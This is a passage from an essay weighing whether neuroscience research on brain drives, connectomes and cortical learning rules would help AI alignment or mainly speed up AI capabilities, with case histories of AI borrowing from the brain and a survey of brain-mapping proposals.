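When Patel pressed him on whether a machine could become highly capable without a rich set of drives, Marblestone said Byrnes was probably right that a machine would need far fewer drives to be smart than to have human ethics. Babies may need eye contact to begin learning from other people, but large language models learned language without it. Marblestone therefore thinks the main reason to understand the steering subsystem is alignment.

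The example of language models is not completely reassuring, because they needed vastly more text than any child hears. Marblestone hopes rewards will explain the brain's ability to learn from little data, so a developer who wanted the same efficiency could still learn something from a baby's drives.

Different drives call for different treatment, however. The drives that would help most with capability tell a young brain what to attend to and when, while those that would help most with alignment make people care how others feel. The two groups overlap somewhat, since an infant who enjoys company will learn more from it, but a detailed account of guilt probably wouldn't help anyone find a faster learning algorithm.

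### Telling others where to look

Publishing a description of how the brain's parts fit together could help an AI developer, even if it included nothing about learning rules. *Two subsystems* contains such an outline, which Byrnes means as a warning but a developer could use as a plan. He predicts that researchers will take the most direct path to AGI by reverse-engineering the learning subsystem and adding a few simple drives. He suggests that a competent researcher might get the drives right after a couple of tries.

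The idea that learning and drives are separate can also give people false reassurance about copying the cortex. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, Jeff Hawkins argues that a cortex has no goals of its own. In Byrnes's paraphrase, Hawkins compares it to a map on a table and concludes that copying the cortex should be safe. Byrnes objects that nobody plans to build a cortex alone, because an AGI will need some source of motivation, and that Hawkins says little about how to design one.

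Most of the outline was public before Byrnes wrote about it. He says that Hawkins, Dileep George and Elon Musk have described something similar, and Asterisk notes that his high-level picture overlaps substantially with LeCun's proposal for AGI. A developer who read only Byrnes's outline would know that the cortex learns, but would still have to find the algorithm it uses.

The outline has also drawn attention to the part of the brain that Byrnes wants people to study. Cell biologists had searched the cortex for decades for what makes people human, but *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* ends with a call to characterise the steering subsystem exhaustively. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne argue that existing brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward and social behaviour, and that mapping them would help people design safer AI. If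 others follow, Byrnes's account may have done more to redirect neuroscience than to speed up AI. But the attention could spread to the cortex too, and a well-known scientist who repeats the idea will reach engineers who would never have read Byrnes's blog.

### Topics from least to most likely to leak

Nobody has measured how often research on each part of the brain helps AI developers, so a ranking has to rest on the arguments for and against each kind of work. From the safest to the most hazardous, a reasonable order is:

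1. **Reflexes and bodily control**, such as swallowing, breathing and goosebumps. An AI has no use for most of these circuits.
2. **The cells behind a particular drive**, such as thirst or loneliness. Finding them reveals what an animal wants but very little about how it learns to get it.
3. **Social rewards that depend on innate cues**, such as a face or a friendly voice. These matter a great deal for alignment, and a developer who cared only about capability could probably do without them.
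4. **The broad division between learning and steering.** It tells developers where to look, but most of them could already have read about it elsewhere.
5. **How drives attach to learned concepts.** A general sketch adds little to existing machine learning, while detailed experiments on Thought Assessors could expose a learning rule.
6. **Drives that guide early learning**, including curiosity, attention to speech, and the order in which such signals switch on. The basic idea of curiosity is already public, but a detailed curriculum from the brain could be a substantial capability insight.
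7. **How teaching signals reach the learner**, including the different kinds of dopamine neuron, the inferior olive, and the control of learning rates. This work describes part of the learning system even when its purpose is to understand rewards.
8. **How the cortex, striatum and cerebellum change in response to those signals.** This is the learning algorithm itself.

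## Would brain maps reveal the learning algorithm?

A map of a whole brain would cover every topic on that list at once, from swallowing to cortical learning. Anyone deciding whether to fund one has to estimate what it would reveal about each part of the brain and whether it would bring the safer discoveries sooner.

To make a connectome, scientists preserve a brain after death, photograph it in minute detail, and use software to trace its neurons and find the synapses between them. In 2023 Byrnes concluded that faster progress in this field would make the arrival of AGI more likely to go well. Two brain-mapping entrepreneurs have since asked the US Congress for $150 million on similar grounds.

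### Byrnes's argument for mapping

The argument has five steps:

1. It would be better to learn how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce social instincts before learning how the cortex learns.
2. The connections in an adult's cortex are mostly the results of learning. They resemble the trained parameters of a neural network, which give only indirect information about the algorithm that set them.
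3. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specific innate circuits, and the wiring of such a circuit is a large part of what researchers want to know about it.
4. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex far more closely than these circuits, so new maps would add more to what they know about drives.
5. Better mapping should speed up the safer discovery more than the dangerous one.

To illustrate the second step, suppose that a program must learn to double a number and has one adjustable connection of strength w. One learning algorithm might measure the error after each attempt and move w in the direction that reduces it. Another might change w at random and keep only the changes that help. Both end with w = 2, so someone who saw only the finished program could not tell which algorithm had trained it.

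Innate circuits are different because genes specify their wiring without a learning algorithm. A map showing the direct link between a mouse's bird detector and its running circuit would explain much of the mouse's reflex to run from birds.

Byrnes does not think a map would be enough, because researchers would still have to interpret the circuits and test their ideas in living animals. He would also like maps to record neuropeptides, signalling molecules that a wiring diagram leaves out. He would prefer maps of human brains because he suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

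### The proposal to map five brains

Marblestone and Payne's essay, published by the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress), proposes funding this idea through a Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative under the US National Science Foundation. The initiative would cost $30 million a year for five years, with about $50 million of the total going to microscopes, robots and data storage and $100 million to running costs.

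The initiative would map the brains of five animals with contrasting social lives: a male and a female laboratory mouse, a monogamous prairie vole, a territorial tree shrew, and a naked mole-rat, which lives in highly cooperative colonies. Researchers could then look for differences in wiring that might explain the differences in behaviour.

Marblestone and Payne say nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. Existing high-resolution maps miss the deep structures because they mostly cover pieces of cortex of about one cubic millimetre. A whole mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres.

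The team would release a pilot map of about ten cubic millimetres in the first year and a complete male mouse brain by the end of the second. In the third year, it would label the reward circuits and open an online viewer that any AI laboratory could use. The fourth year would include a public event where alignment researchers would search the maps for circuits that might inspire better reward functions.

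Byrnes's reasoning supports only part of this plan. The initiative would map five whole brains, so it would publish maps of the cortex as well as the hypothalamus. Marblestone and Payne also promise benefits that have little to do with safety, including more efficient computer chips, training in "brain-inspired AI engineering" and American leadership in AI. Both have a professional interest too, since Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, the organisation behind the mapping group E11 Bio, and Payne runs E11.

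### What a cubic millimetre of cortex revealed

The best test of Byrnes's second step is MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), the largest project to combine data on wiring and activity from the same piece of cortex. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, sponsored the project and, as the name suggests, was interested in AI from the start.

Francis Crick wrote in 1979 that it was no use asking for the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) describe something close to this in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They showed videos to one mouse and recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex. They then worked around the clock for 12 days to cut the tissue into almost 28,000 slices, and imaged them with five electron microscopes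 over six months. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, and anyone can download it.

#### Neurons that respond alike

In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used these data to ask which neurons connect to each other. They corrected the tracing of 148 neurons and identified 4,811 neurons that received signals from them. They compared these connected pairs with pairs whose branches came within five thousandths of a millimetre of each other but did not form a synapse.

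Neurons that responded to similar features of a video were more likely to connect, even across layers and areas of the cortex. Synapses between similar neurons also tended to be larger, though the reported correlation was only 0.032, where 1 is perfect. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* found the same preference in 706 connected pairs, using another measure of similarity. Those pairs came from the same mouse, so they do not show how well this preference holds in other animals.

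One would expect this pattern from Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. But Ding and colleagues also trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images by gradient descent, the standard method in AI, which adjusts each connection according to how it affects the error. The network developed the same preference to a similar degree. It lost more accuracy when they removed connections between similar units than when they removed randomly chosen connections of equal strength.

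The experiment supports Byrnes. Two different learning rules can produce the same wiring pattern, so finding the pattern in a mouse does not reveal which rule the mouse uses. The pattern also gives an AI developer little to copy, because an ordinary network acquires it through training.

#### Traces of a learning rule

However, some learning rules leave more distinctive traces. Under the simplest Hebbian rule, a connection changes in proportion to xy, where x is the activity of the neuron that sends the signal and y is the activity of the one that receives it. If both are always positive, the connection grows without limit. Oja's rule prevents this with a second term:

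change in w ∝ xy − y²w

Suppose a neuron has two inputs that always have the same activity x, so that y = (w₁ + w₂)x. The connections stop changing when xy = y²w for each of them, which gives w = x/y = 1/(w₁ + w₂). Both connections therefore settle at about 0.71, and their squares add up to 1. If researchers measured thousands of neurons and found that the squares of each neuron's connection strengths added up to a similar total, they would have reason to suspect a rule of this kind.

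In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of evidence in an earlier, smaller MICrONS map. They say they used it "to identify constraints on the learning algorithms employed by the cortex". The map included 1,960 synapses between 334 neurons of one type, and they estimated each synapse's strength from its size.

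Synapse sizes fell into two overlapping groups, small and large. The most informative cases were 160 pairs of neurons in which one cell connected to the other through two separate synapses. In the best-fitting model, both synapses were small in 49% of these pairs and both were large in 33%. Only 18% had one of each, whereas about 49% would have if the two sizes were independent. Once this grouping was accounted for, the sizes of the two synapses showed little or no correlation.

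Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that learning may flip these synapses between two states, while other processes make their sizes drift at random. Most artificial networks instead learn by making many small changes to each connection. If the suggestion is right, a map of the cortex has already ruled out some theories of how the cortex learns. One would not expect this from Byrnes's comparison with trained parameters.

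The finding is far from a learning algorithm. The evidence for two distinct peaks was barely statistically significant, and the peaks disappeared when the researchers included synapses from other cell types. They call their argument for switches tentative. Even if they are right, a developer would need to know what flips the switch, which the map does not show.

### Adding recordings of activity

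Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues, in *Model based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, write the unknown learning rule in a general form:

Δw = g(x, y, w, r)

Here Δw is the change in a connection's current strength w, x and y are the activities of the two neurons, and r is the reward. Finding the learning rule means finding the function g, which might be xy, as in simple Hebbian learning, or xr if dopamine controls the change.

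A connectome gives an estimate of w at the moment the animal died. Recordings of activity supply x and y, and the experimenter may know r. Nobody can directly measure all the changes in w while an animal learns, so Mehta and colleagues developed a method that estimates the learning rule from neural activity or behaviour. A wiring map could make this easier because it shows which neurons could have influenced each other.

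MICrONS provides only some of the data this method needs. The mouse watched videos over about a week but was not learning a task, and the microscopes imaged its synapses only once. A more hazardous project would record activity in the cortex throughout an animal's training and then map the same tissue.

Even those data might fit several rules. *Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules* trained a model to recover a known rule from simulated activity and found that different rules could generate the same activity. The study focused on Oja's rule, so the problem might be less or more severe for other rules. *Memory by a thousand rules* (Confavreux, Harrington and colleagues, 2025) also reports "variety & degeneracy" among learning rules, where degeneracy means that different rules have the same effect.

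This ambiguity may not matter to an AI developer, who would be happy with any rule that learns as well as the brain's.

Scientists can also study learning rules more directly in living animals. Technology Networks' *Neurons use multiple plasticity rules for learning behavior* describes a 2025 study by William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama, who found that different parts of a single neuron follow different rules as an animal learns. The article suggests that giving each artificial neuron several rules might improve AI. This is the kind of capability insight Byrnes worries about, and it came from watching animals learn rather than from a connectome.

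Interpreting a finished map remains very difficult. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, helps run a challenge that offers $100,000 to the first person to decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of a brain. Nobody has won, even though memories should be among the things the cortex's wiring records most directly if that wiring mostly consists of what an animal has learned.

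Comparing many maps could reveal more about the learning algorithm. Maps of a hundred brains from animals at different ages or stages of training would show how wiring changes with experience, even though each map is a single snapshot. Biologists have already mapped the worm *C. elegans* at five stages of development. Byrnes's argument is strongest when only a few adult brains have been mapped, and it gets weaker as mapping becomes cheap enough to compare many.

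### Copying the wiring without the learning rule

An engineer can use a brain's wiring without understanding how the brain learns, by copying the pattern of connections and training their strengths with ordinary machine learning.

Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus and the University of Tübingen did this with the visual system of a fruit fly. Balwit explains in *Barcoding Brains* that they built a network with the fly's connections among about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, left other properties adjustable, and trained it to detect motion in videos. Its artificial neurons came to respond much as the real ones do. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) also fixes the fly's wiring, trains one number for each connection, and compares the result with randomly rewired networks.

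Others have begun to use the mouse cortex. *BioNIC* (2026) bases an image classifier on the MICrONS map. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases for recurrent* (2026) uses the positions, connections and activity of neurons in the same dataset to shape artificial networks. Flourish, the company looking for the cortex's algorithm, is also collecting this kind of data.

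Byrnes's comparison with trained parameters leaves out the cortex's large-scale wiring plan. In his own account, genes supply this plan as well as the learning algorithm, and a map might reveal some of it. The part it revealed would be a capability insight if neural networks that copied it learned faster or needed less data than ordinary ones. But Bae and colleagues have already released a map of a cubic millimetre of cortex, so another map would be most useful to developers if it showed something new, such as how distant areas of the cortex connect.

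### The race between emulation and brain-like AGI

Byrnes also supports connectomics because he would like someone to emulate a human brain before anyone builds AGI. He prefers this order because people have a better idea of what to expect from an emulated person than from an unfamiliar machine. But he thinks it is unlikely, since scientists who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could also build brain-like AGI, and someone would probably do that first.

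Developing brain-like AGI is easier than emulating a particular person's brain, because an emulation must contain whatever stores that person's memories, whereas the developer needs only a system that can learn.

Having a complete human connectome before scientists worked out the brain's algorithms could narrow this gap, because the emulation team would not have to spend years scanning a brain while its competitors trained an AI. Byrnes thinks the two teams might then finish close together, and that with luck and very good secrecy there could be a few years in which only emulations existed.

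He lists several ways this could fail:

- The algorithms might run best on a computer in a form that cannot hold a person's existing memories without losing some of them.
- Developers might be able to fill gaps in their knowledge with artificial parts long before an emulation was possible.
- The stored map might lack some necessary information.
- An adult brain, after a lifetime of controlling one body, might cope badly without it.

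Missing information is a particular problem for a map made in advance, because scientists would have to choose what to record before they knew which details mattered. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that scanning destroys the brain, so a team that failed to record an important molecule could not scan the same brain again. If scientists chose badly, the map might be useless for emulation but still help someone build AI.

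The same memo warns that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for changing its connections might still think coherently, but its personality and emotions could drift as if it were taking a drug every day.

The memo suggests learning those rules by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and examining each at a chosen time. A million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed. These experiments would study the learning algorithm directly, so emulation eventually requires the research that Byrnes wants to delay.

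The memo nevertheless considers the danger small. It estimates that $100 million of emulation funding before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to progress in AI and the funded work would be a small part of neuroscience. The same money would bring emulation forward by about nine days. The one-day figure comes from a rough appendix that Anthropic's model Claude mostly wrote, and it is an average. If there were a small chance that mapping would reveal a powerful algorithm, most of the risk would lie in that case.

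### How far mapping has got

In 2023 Byrnes thought it was "not crazy" to hope for connectomes of whole primate brains in the 2020s and human brains in the 2030s, though he later called this a weak claim. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that led work on the fly connectome told him that even mapping a whole mouse brain within about ten years would be somewhat optimistic. At the end of 2026 nobody has finished a whole mouse connectome, so a primate one this decade looks unlikely.

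The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes progress in five species:

| Animal | Best wiring maps | Best simulations |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (302 neurons) | About ten complete nervous systems | Simple behaviour in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly (about 140,000 neurons) | Complete adult brains | Predictions of circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brains photographed, with tracing under way | Accurate models of particular circuits, such as one that controls the eyes |
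| Mouse (about 70 million neurons) | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | Detailed models of parts of the cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human (about 86 billion neurons) | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tests at nearly full scale with highly simplified neurons |

Researchers continue to build larger simulations. The Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a model of the mouse cortex that runs on a supercomputer. But scientists can simulate far more neurons than they can map accurately, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies experimental data, not computers or algorithms, as the main bottleneck in emulation.

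The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen quickly, from about $16,500 in today's money for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects about $1 by 2030, which would put a mouse brain at $70 million and a human brain at $86 billion. Marblestone and Payne budget $30 million for each brain, or about 43 cents per neuron for a mouse, so they assume faster progress than this already optimistic projection.

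Most of the expense comes from correcting the software's mistakes. Asimov Press reports a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust that photographing a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. E11 hopes to avoid much of this work by giving neurons identifying labels. Harmless viruses carry genes for small proteins into the brain, and each cell makes a random combination of them. The team then swells the tissue with a gel like the one in nappies, so that ordinary light microscopes can show fine detail. They also stain the proteins with fluorescent dyes. Software can then match two fragments of a neuron by their colours, even if it fails to trace the neuron between them.

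According to Balwit, whose reporting Convergent Research funded, E11 aims to deliver a mouse connectome in five years for $100 million. She says nobody yet knows how much labour the labels will save.

Mapping a human brain would be a much larger undertaking. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning one in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and at least a thousand workers, and considers it very unlikely that anyone will do this before AGI arrives. If so, the case for mapping brains gets little support from Byrnes's hope of having a human connectome in storage, and depends mostly on what maps of other animals' brains reveal about drives.

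### Conditions that would keep the advantage

A mapping project could improve its odds by starting with the hypothalamus and brainstem. Marblestone and Payne's pilot volume of ten cubic millimetres could come from these regions instead of the cortex. Researchers could trace many local circuits without mapping the rest of the brain, but they would miss long connections that carry learned information to the drives. They would also have to decide whether to publish where dopamine neurons send signals to the learning regions.

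The choice of animals also matters. It would be useful to compare voles that form lasting bonds with related voles that do not, because a difference between their hypothalamic circuits might explain the difference in behaviour. Mice at different stages of training would be a poor choice for Byrnes's purposes, because they would mainly show how experience changes the brain. Human tissue would be the most relevant to human kindness, and a human hypothalamus would be far easier to map than a whole human brain.

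A similar distinction applies to recordings of neural activity. Recording the hypothalamus while an animal meets a friend or a rival would help explain its social drives, whereas recording the cortex during weeks of training would help reveal its learning rule. This creates a conflict between Byrnes's two reasons for supporting connectomics. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls for wiring, activity and molecular data from the same animals, along with experiments that switch neurons on and off. This work is sensible preparation for emulation, but in the cortex it would also be a good way to look for the learning algorithm.

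A project that had to photograph whole brains could publish its maps of the steering regions first and hold back those of the cortex. This would conflict with part of Marblestone and Payne's case for public funding, which is that everyone could use the data. The project could still delay releasing the cortical maps, or give access only to researchers with a medical or safety purpose.

None of these conditions would control the mapping technology. E11 plans to release its methods openly, and a labelling technique that works in the hypothalamus should also work in the cortex. If the technology cuts the cost of mapping a mouse brain from billions of dollars to tens of millions, an AI company could afford to map a hundred cortices itself.

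## Do AI developers use findings from neuroscience?

Publishing findings about the brain is hazardous only if AI developers can use them and choose to. People who have examined the record disagree about how often developers have done so.

Early computer scientists had the brain in mind. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* recounts that John von Neumann's 49-page report outlining the modern digital computer in 1945 cited only one other work, a 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed how networks of simplified neurons could carry out logic. Artificial neural networks descend from the same paper.

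*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis et al., 2017) argued that the brain is still a rich source of new algorithms. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, so the paper also shows what one leading developer wanted. If scientists discovered a form of biological computation critical to some mental ability, he and his colleagues would consider it "an excellent candidate for incorporation into artificial systems". Gershman (2024) reviewed the standard success stories of neuroscience contributing to AI in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* and was less impressed. He concluded that the brain had loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas had mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

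### The visual cortex and convolutional networks

Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, are the most familiar example of AI borrowing from the brain. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described neurons in a cat's visual cortex, now called simple cells, that respond only to light in a particular part of the visual field. They later described complex cells, which respond to a suitable edge anywhere in a somewhat larger area.

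Kunihiko Fukushima imitated both types in the neocognitron, a pattern-recognition network he published in 1980. Some of its layers detected features, and others let the network tolerate small shifts in the features' positions. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten digits.

Engineers also made a change that had no basis in the biology. A convolutional layer uses the same small detector at every position in an image. Suppose an image is 100 by 100 pixels and each detector covers a 5-by-5 patch. The network would have to learn 250,000 connection strengths if each of the 10,000 positions had its own detector, but it has to learn only 25 if they all share one.

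Gershman points out that Hubel and Wiesel's own data contradict this assumption. The cells they recorded responded to areas that ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across and had different shapes. Thirty-six cells responded to only one eye, while nine responded to either. In 1974 they also reported that cells respond to larger areas farther from the centre of gaze. Although the assumption was wrong about cats, it greatly reduced what a network had to learn.

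AI engineers therefore borrowed a general layout from the visual cortex, with local detectors arranged in layers, and supplied the copying of detectors and the training method themselves. They might have found the layout without the biology. In the late 1980s Alexander Waibel and colleagues built a speech-recognition network that reused the same connections at successive moments of a recording. They did this because a sound can begin at any time, which they could know without studying the visual cortex.

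Later work suggests that the layout was useful but replaceable. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into patches and fed them to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, but better when trained on about 300 million. Hubel and Wiesel's discovery probably made good computer vision arrive sooner, but nobody can say by how many years.

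### Memory replay

Rats seem to rehearse their experiences while they sleep. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in the hippocampus that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it next slept. The following year McNaughton, James McClelland and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, then replays them so that the cortex can learn them gradually, mixed with older ones. Without this mixing, they argued, new learning might overwrite what the animal already knew.

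DeepMind used a similar technique in the program that made it famous, which learned to play dozens of Atari games from screen images. The program stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them. Without this replay, it would have trained on long runs of nearly identical frames, which makes learning unstable. In a 2015 *Nature* paper, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues called replay "biologically inspired" and reported that the program scored about 317 points in *Breakout* with it and about 10 without it.

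However, the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had published the technique, "experience replay", in 1992, before Wilson and McNaughton's experiment. He introduced it because a learning program that uses each experience only once is wasteful, especially if the experience was rare or a robot had to damage itself to get it. Neuroscientists already suspected that sleep helped to store memories, but Lin's argument didn't depend on that.

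DeepMind could therefore have taken replay entirely from computer science. Knowing that the brain does something similar may still have made the old technique look more promising, particularly to Hassabis, who had studied the hippocampus for his doctorate. This influence would be modest, but a company with hundreds of techniques to try could save a lot of time by knowing which ones the brain uses.

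### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Q-learning belongs to a family of methods called temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from the difference between one prediction of future reward and the next. Without any discount for delay, the prediction error is:

error = reward + new prediction − old prediction

Suppose that a monkey has learned that a light means it will soon get one unit of juice. The rule gives these errors:

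| Event | Reward | New prediction | Old prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The light comes on unexpectedly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The juice arrives as expected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that had learned to expect juice after a signal. The neurons fired when the signal appeared, did not respond to the expected juice, and briefly stopped firing if the juice did not come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained the recordings with temporal-difference learning.

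By then the algorithm was about a decade old. Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto had drawn on psychologists' studies of how animals learn to associate events, but Gershman doubts that even those studies led them directly to the algorithm. They published a model of such learning in 1981 and a better one, based on temporal differences, in 1990. The evidence about animals was largely the same both times, but Sutton had worked out the engineering problem in between.

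Sometimes an AI method comes before the related neuroscience finding. In 2017, DeepMind researchers improved a game-playing program by having it predict the whole range of rewards it might receive instead of the average. Three years later, DeepMind and a Harvard laboratory reported evidence that dopamine neurons in mice do something similar.

AI would clearly have had temporal-difference learning without the discoveries about dopamine, but those discoveries may have helped AI developers somewhat by confirming the idea. Gershman recommends looking for convergence between the two fields. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, that is a good clue that the engineers are on the right track. A neuroscience paper could therefore be hazardous even if every idea in it came from computer science, because developers might learn from it which of their existing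 ideas deserves more money.

### What citation studies have found

Citation studies cover far more research than a few case histories can. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used a large database of papers and their references to follow AI research from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, whereas modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. The study also found that AI research had come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science.

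*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 and found that, overall, AI's reliance on other disciplines grew. This does not establish that neuroscience became more influential, because the growth could reflect more borrowing from fields such as medicine or linguistics.

Renato Duarte found a growing link between neuroscience and AI in his citation analysis for The Transmitter, but the link is narrow. Neuroscience mostly received tools from AI, and much of what AI took from neuroscience was classical concepts. He thinks AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles". This fits the case histories, in which AI researchers used old, general ideas and worked out most of the details themselves.

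Ideas from AI have not spread evenly through neuroscience either. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) maps neuroscience papers by topic and measures how widely the papers citing each one are scattered across that map. It reports that AI-related papers have had a limited spread, although they briefly spread more widely than other papers in 1976 and 1989.

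Two commentaries in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* section give reasons to doubt that neuroscience has had little influence on AI. According to one, citations may miss ideas that people carried with them when they moved between the fields. According to the other, the absolute number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience is rising. For example, if 5% of 2,000 AI papers drew on neuroscience in one year and 1% of 50,000 did so some years later, neuroscience's share would have fallen by four-fifths, but the number of papers would have risen from 100 to 500. The number matters more than the share for hazards, because a single useful finding could be enough to create one.

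Citation studies also miss any borrowing in research that companies keep to themselves.

### Engineering and scale

The transformer is the sceptics' best example. In the mid-2010s, many AI researchers processed language with recurrent networks, which carry information from one word to the next in their internal activity, somewhat as a brain does. Transformers replaced them after 2017. A transformer can process all the words in a passage together, with each word tagged with its position. The essay in The Transmitter describes this design as strikingly unlike the brain and predicts that neuroscience and AI will continue to diverge.

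Even the transformer's "attention" is less like biological attention than its name suggests. It scores how strongly each word relates to every other, which is not what most neuroscientists mean by attention. It also requires the network to multiply two patterns of activity, an awkward operation for neurons. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, however, counts architectures for attention among the biological features behind deep learning's success, though he acknowledges that standard deep learning depends on a biologically implausible method of passing errors back through the network.

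Lists of ideas that AI took from neuroscience can also include techniques that merely resemble something in the brain. The essay matches dropout, which switches off random units during training, with the random failure of real synapses. But when Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues explained their motivation for dropout in 2014, they compared it to sexual reproduction, which forces genes to work well in many different combinations.

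Rich Sutton made a broader case for scale in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that in chess, Go, speech and vision, general methods with more computing power eventually beat systems built on researchers' own understanding of the problem. This is a good reason to doubt that copying many details of the brain would help. But if Byrnes is right that the cortex's learning algorithm is itself a general method that needs far less data than today's, Sutton's argument is no reason for developers to ignore it.

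### Flourish and the new demand

News broke on 4 June 2026 that investors had put $500 million into Flourish, a company founded in 2025 to develop AI inspired by the human brain. The deal valued the company at $2.5 billion, according to Deutscher. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money, and the other investors included GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company.

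One founder, Rob Williams, is a former Amazon executive. The other, Thomas Reardon, is a neuroscientist who helped develop Internet Explorer and later co-founded CTRL-Labs, which Meta bought in 2019. Meta now uses CTRL-Labs' technology in a wristband that lets people control smart glasses with hand gestures. Reardon has already turned research on the nervous system into a commercial product, though reading signals at the wrist is very different from discovering how the cortex learns.

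Flourish's main stated goal is to reduce energy use. The company says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that energy use by more than a factor of ten. If a brain runs on about 20 watts, that would be a cut from about 600 watts to less than 60. The comparison is rough, because a graphics card and a brain do different amounts and kinds of work.

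Flourish's other plans would add to what AI can do. It wants to release a model that can keep learning on consumer devices, and is reportedly negotiating with a chipmaker over a processor to run it. It is also developing a memory system that would reduce the data needed for training. Etter lists the difficulty of accumulating knowledge gradually among the main weaknesses of deep learning, so a solution would be valuable to almost any AI company.

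Flourish is building its own neuroscience laboratory, with electron microscopes, to look for these improvements. The laboratory will study cortical columns, the repeating units that also inspired the Thousand Brains Project. One of Flourish's neuroscientists has said the company wants to collect data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.

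Gershman's 2024 paper casts doubt on whether collecting data will be enough. He argues that computational principles are not obvious from measurements alone, so researchers have to know what kind of structure they are looking for. In neuroscience, that knowledge has often come from other fields, such as information theory and statistical mechanics. The Transmitter's essay makes the related point that access to every connection in ChatGPT has not given its engineers an immediate or deep understanding of how it works.

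These objections make Flourish less likely to succeed alone, but if the company has plenty of data and lacks a theory, a safety researcher's theory of the cortex could be what it needs most. Leo Gao's point that AI researchers ignore most speculative ideas applies less to Flourish, because it has a much narrower interest and a laboratory where it could test such a theory.

One of Flourish's competitors, the Biological Computing Co., is working with Amazon's cloud business to improve AI in data centres using research on brain cells, according to *The Biological Computing Co. teams up with AWS* (Takahashi, 2026).

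### Why a neuroscientist's intentions do not matter

Byrnes argues that working out an algorithm that AGI needs is part of inventing AGI, whatever the researcher's reason for doing it. Most neuroscientists have no wish to build AGI, but one who discovers how the cortex learns while looking for a treatment for epilepsy has still solved part of the developers' problem.

AI developers have used findings from neuroscience to design convolutional networks. Hubel and Wiesel were trying to understand vision, and 21 years later Fukushima published a network based on their work. He could use their findings whether or not they wanted that outcome or even knew him.

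A researcher's intentions can still affect how easy a discovery is to use. A physiologist might report how a synapse changes after a series of electrical pulses without explaining what the change accomplishes. A safety researcher who wants programmers to understand her would explain the mechanism's purpose and perhaps outline the code. That is helpful if she is describing compassion, but if she is describing how the cortex learns, she has done some of an AI company's work, and her good intentions could make her account more hazardous than the physiologist's.

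### Is past influence a guide to the future?

Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI has drawn little from neuroscience so far, and attributes this to neuroscience's slow progress. *What comes after transformers?* (2024), a survey of deep learning, gives a similar explanation. The sceptics argue instead that engineers working with digital computers have better options than copying the brain. If Benson-Tilsen is right, AI could suddenly draw much more from neuroscience once someone understands the cortex, though it might still draw little if the sceptics are right.

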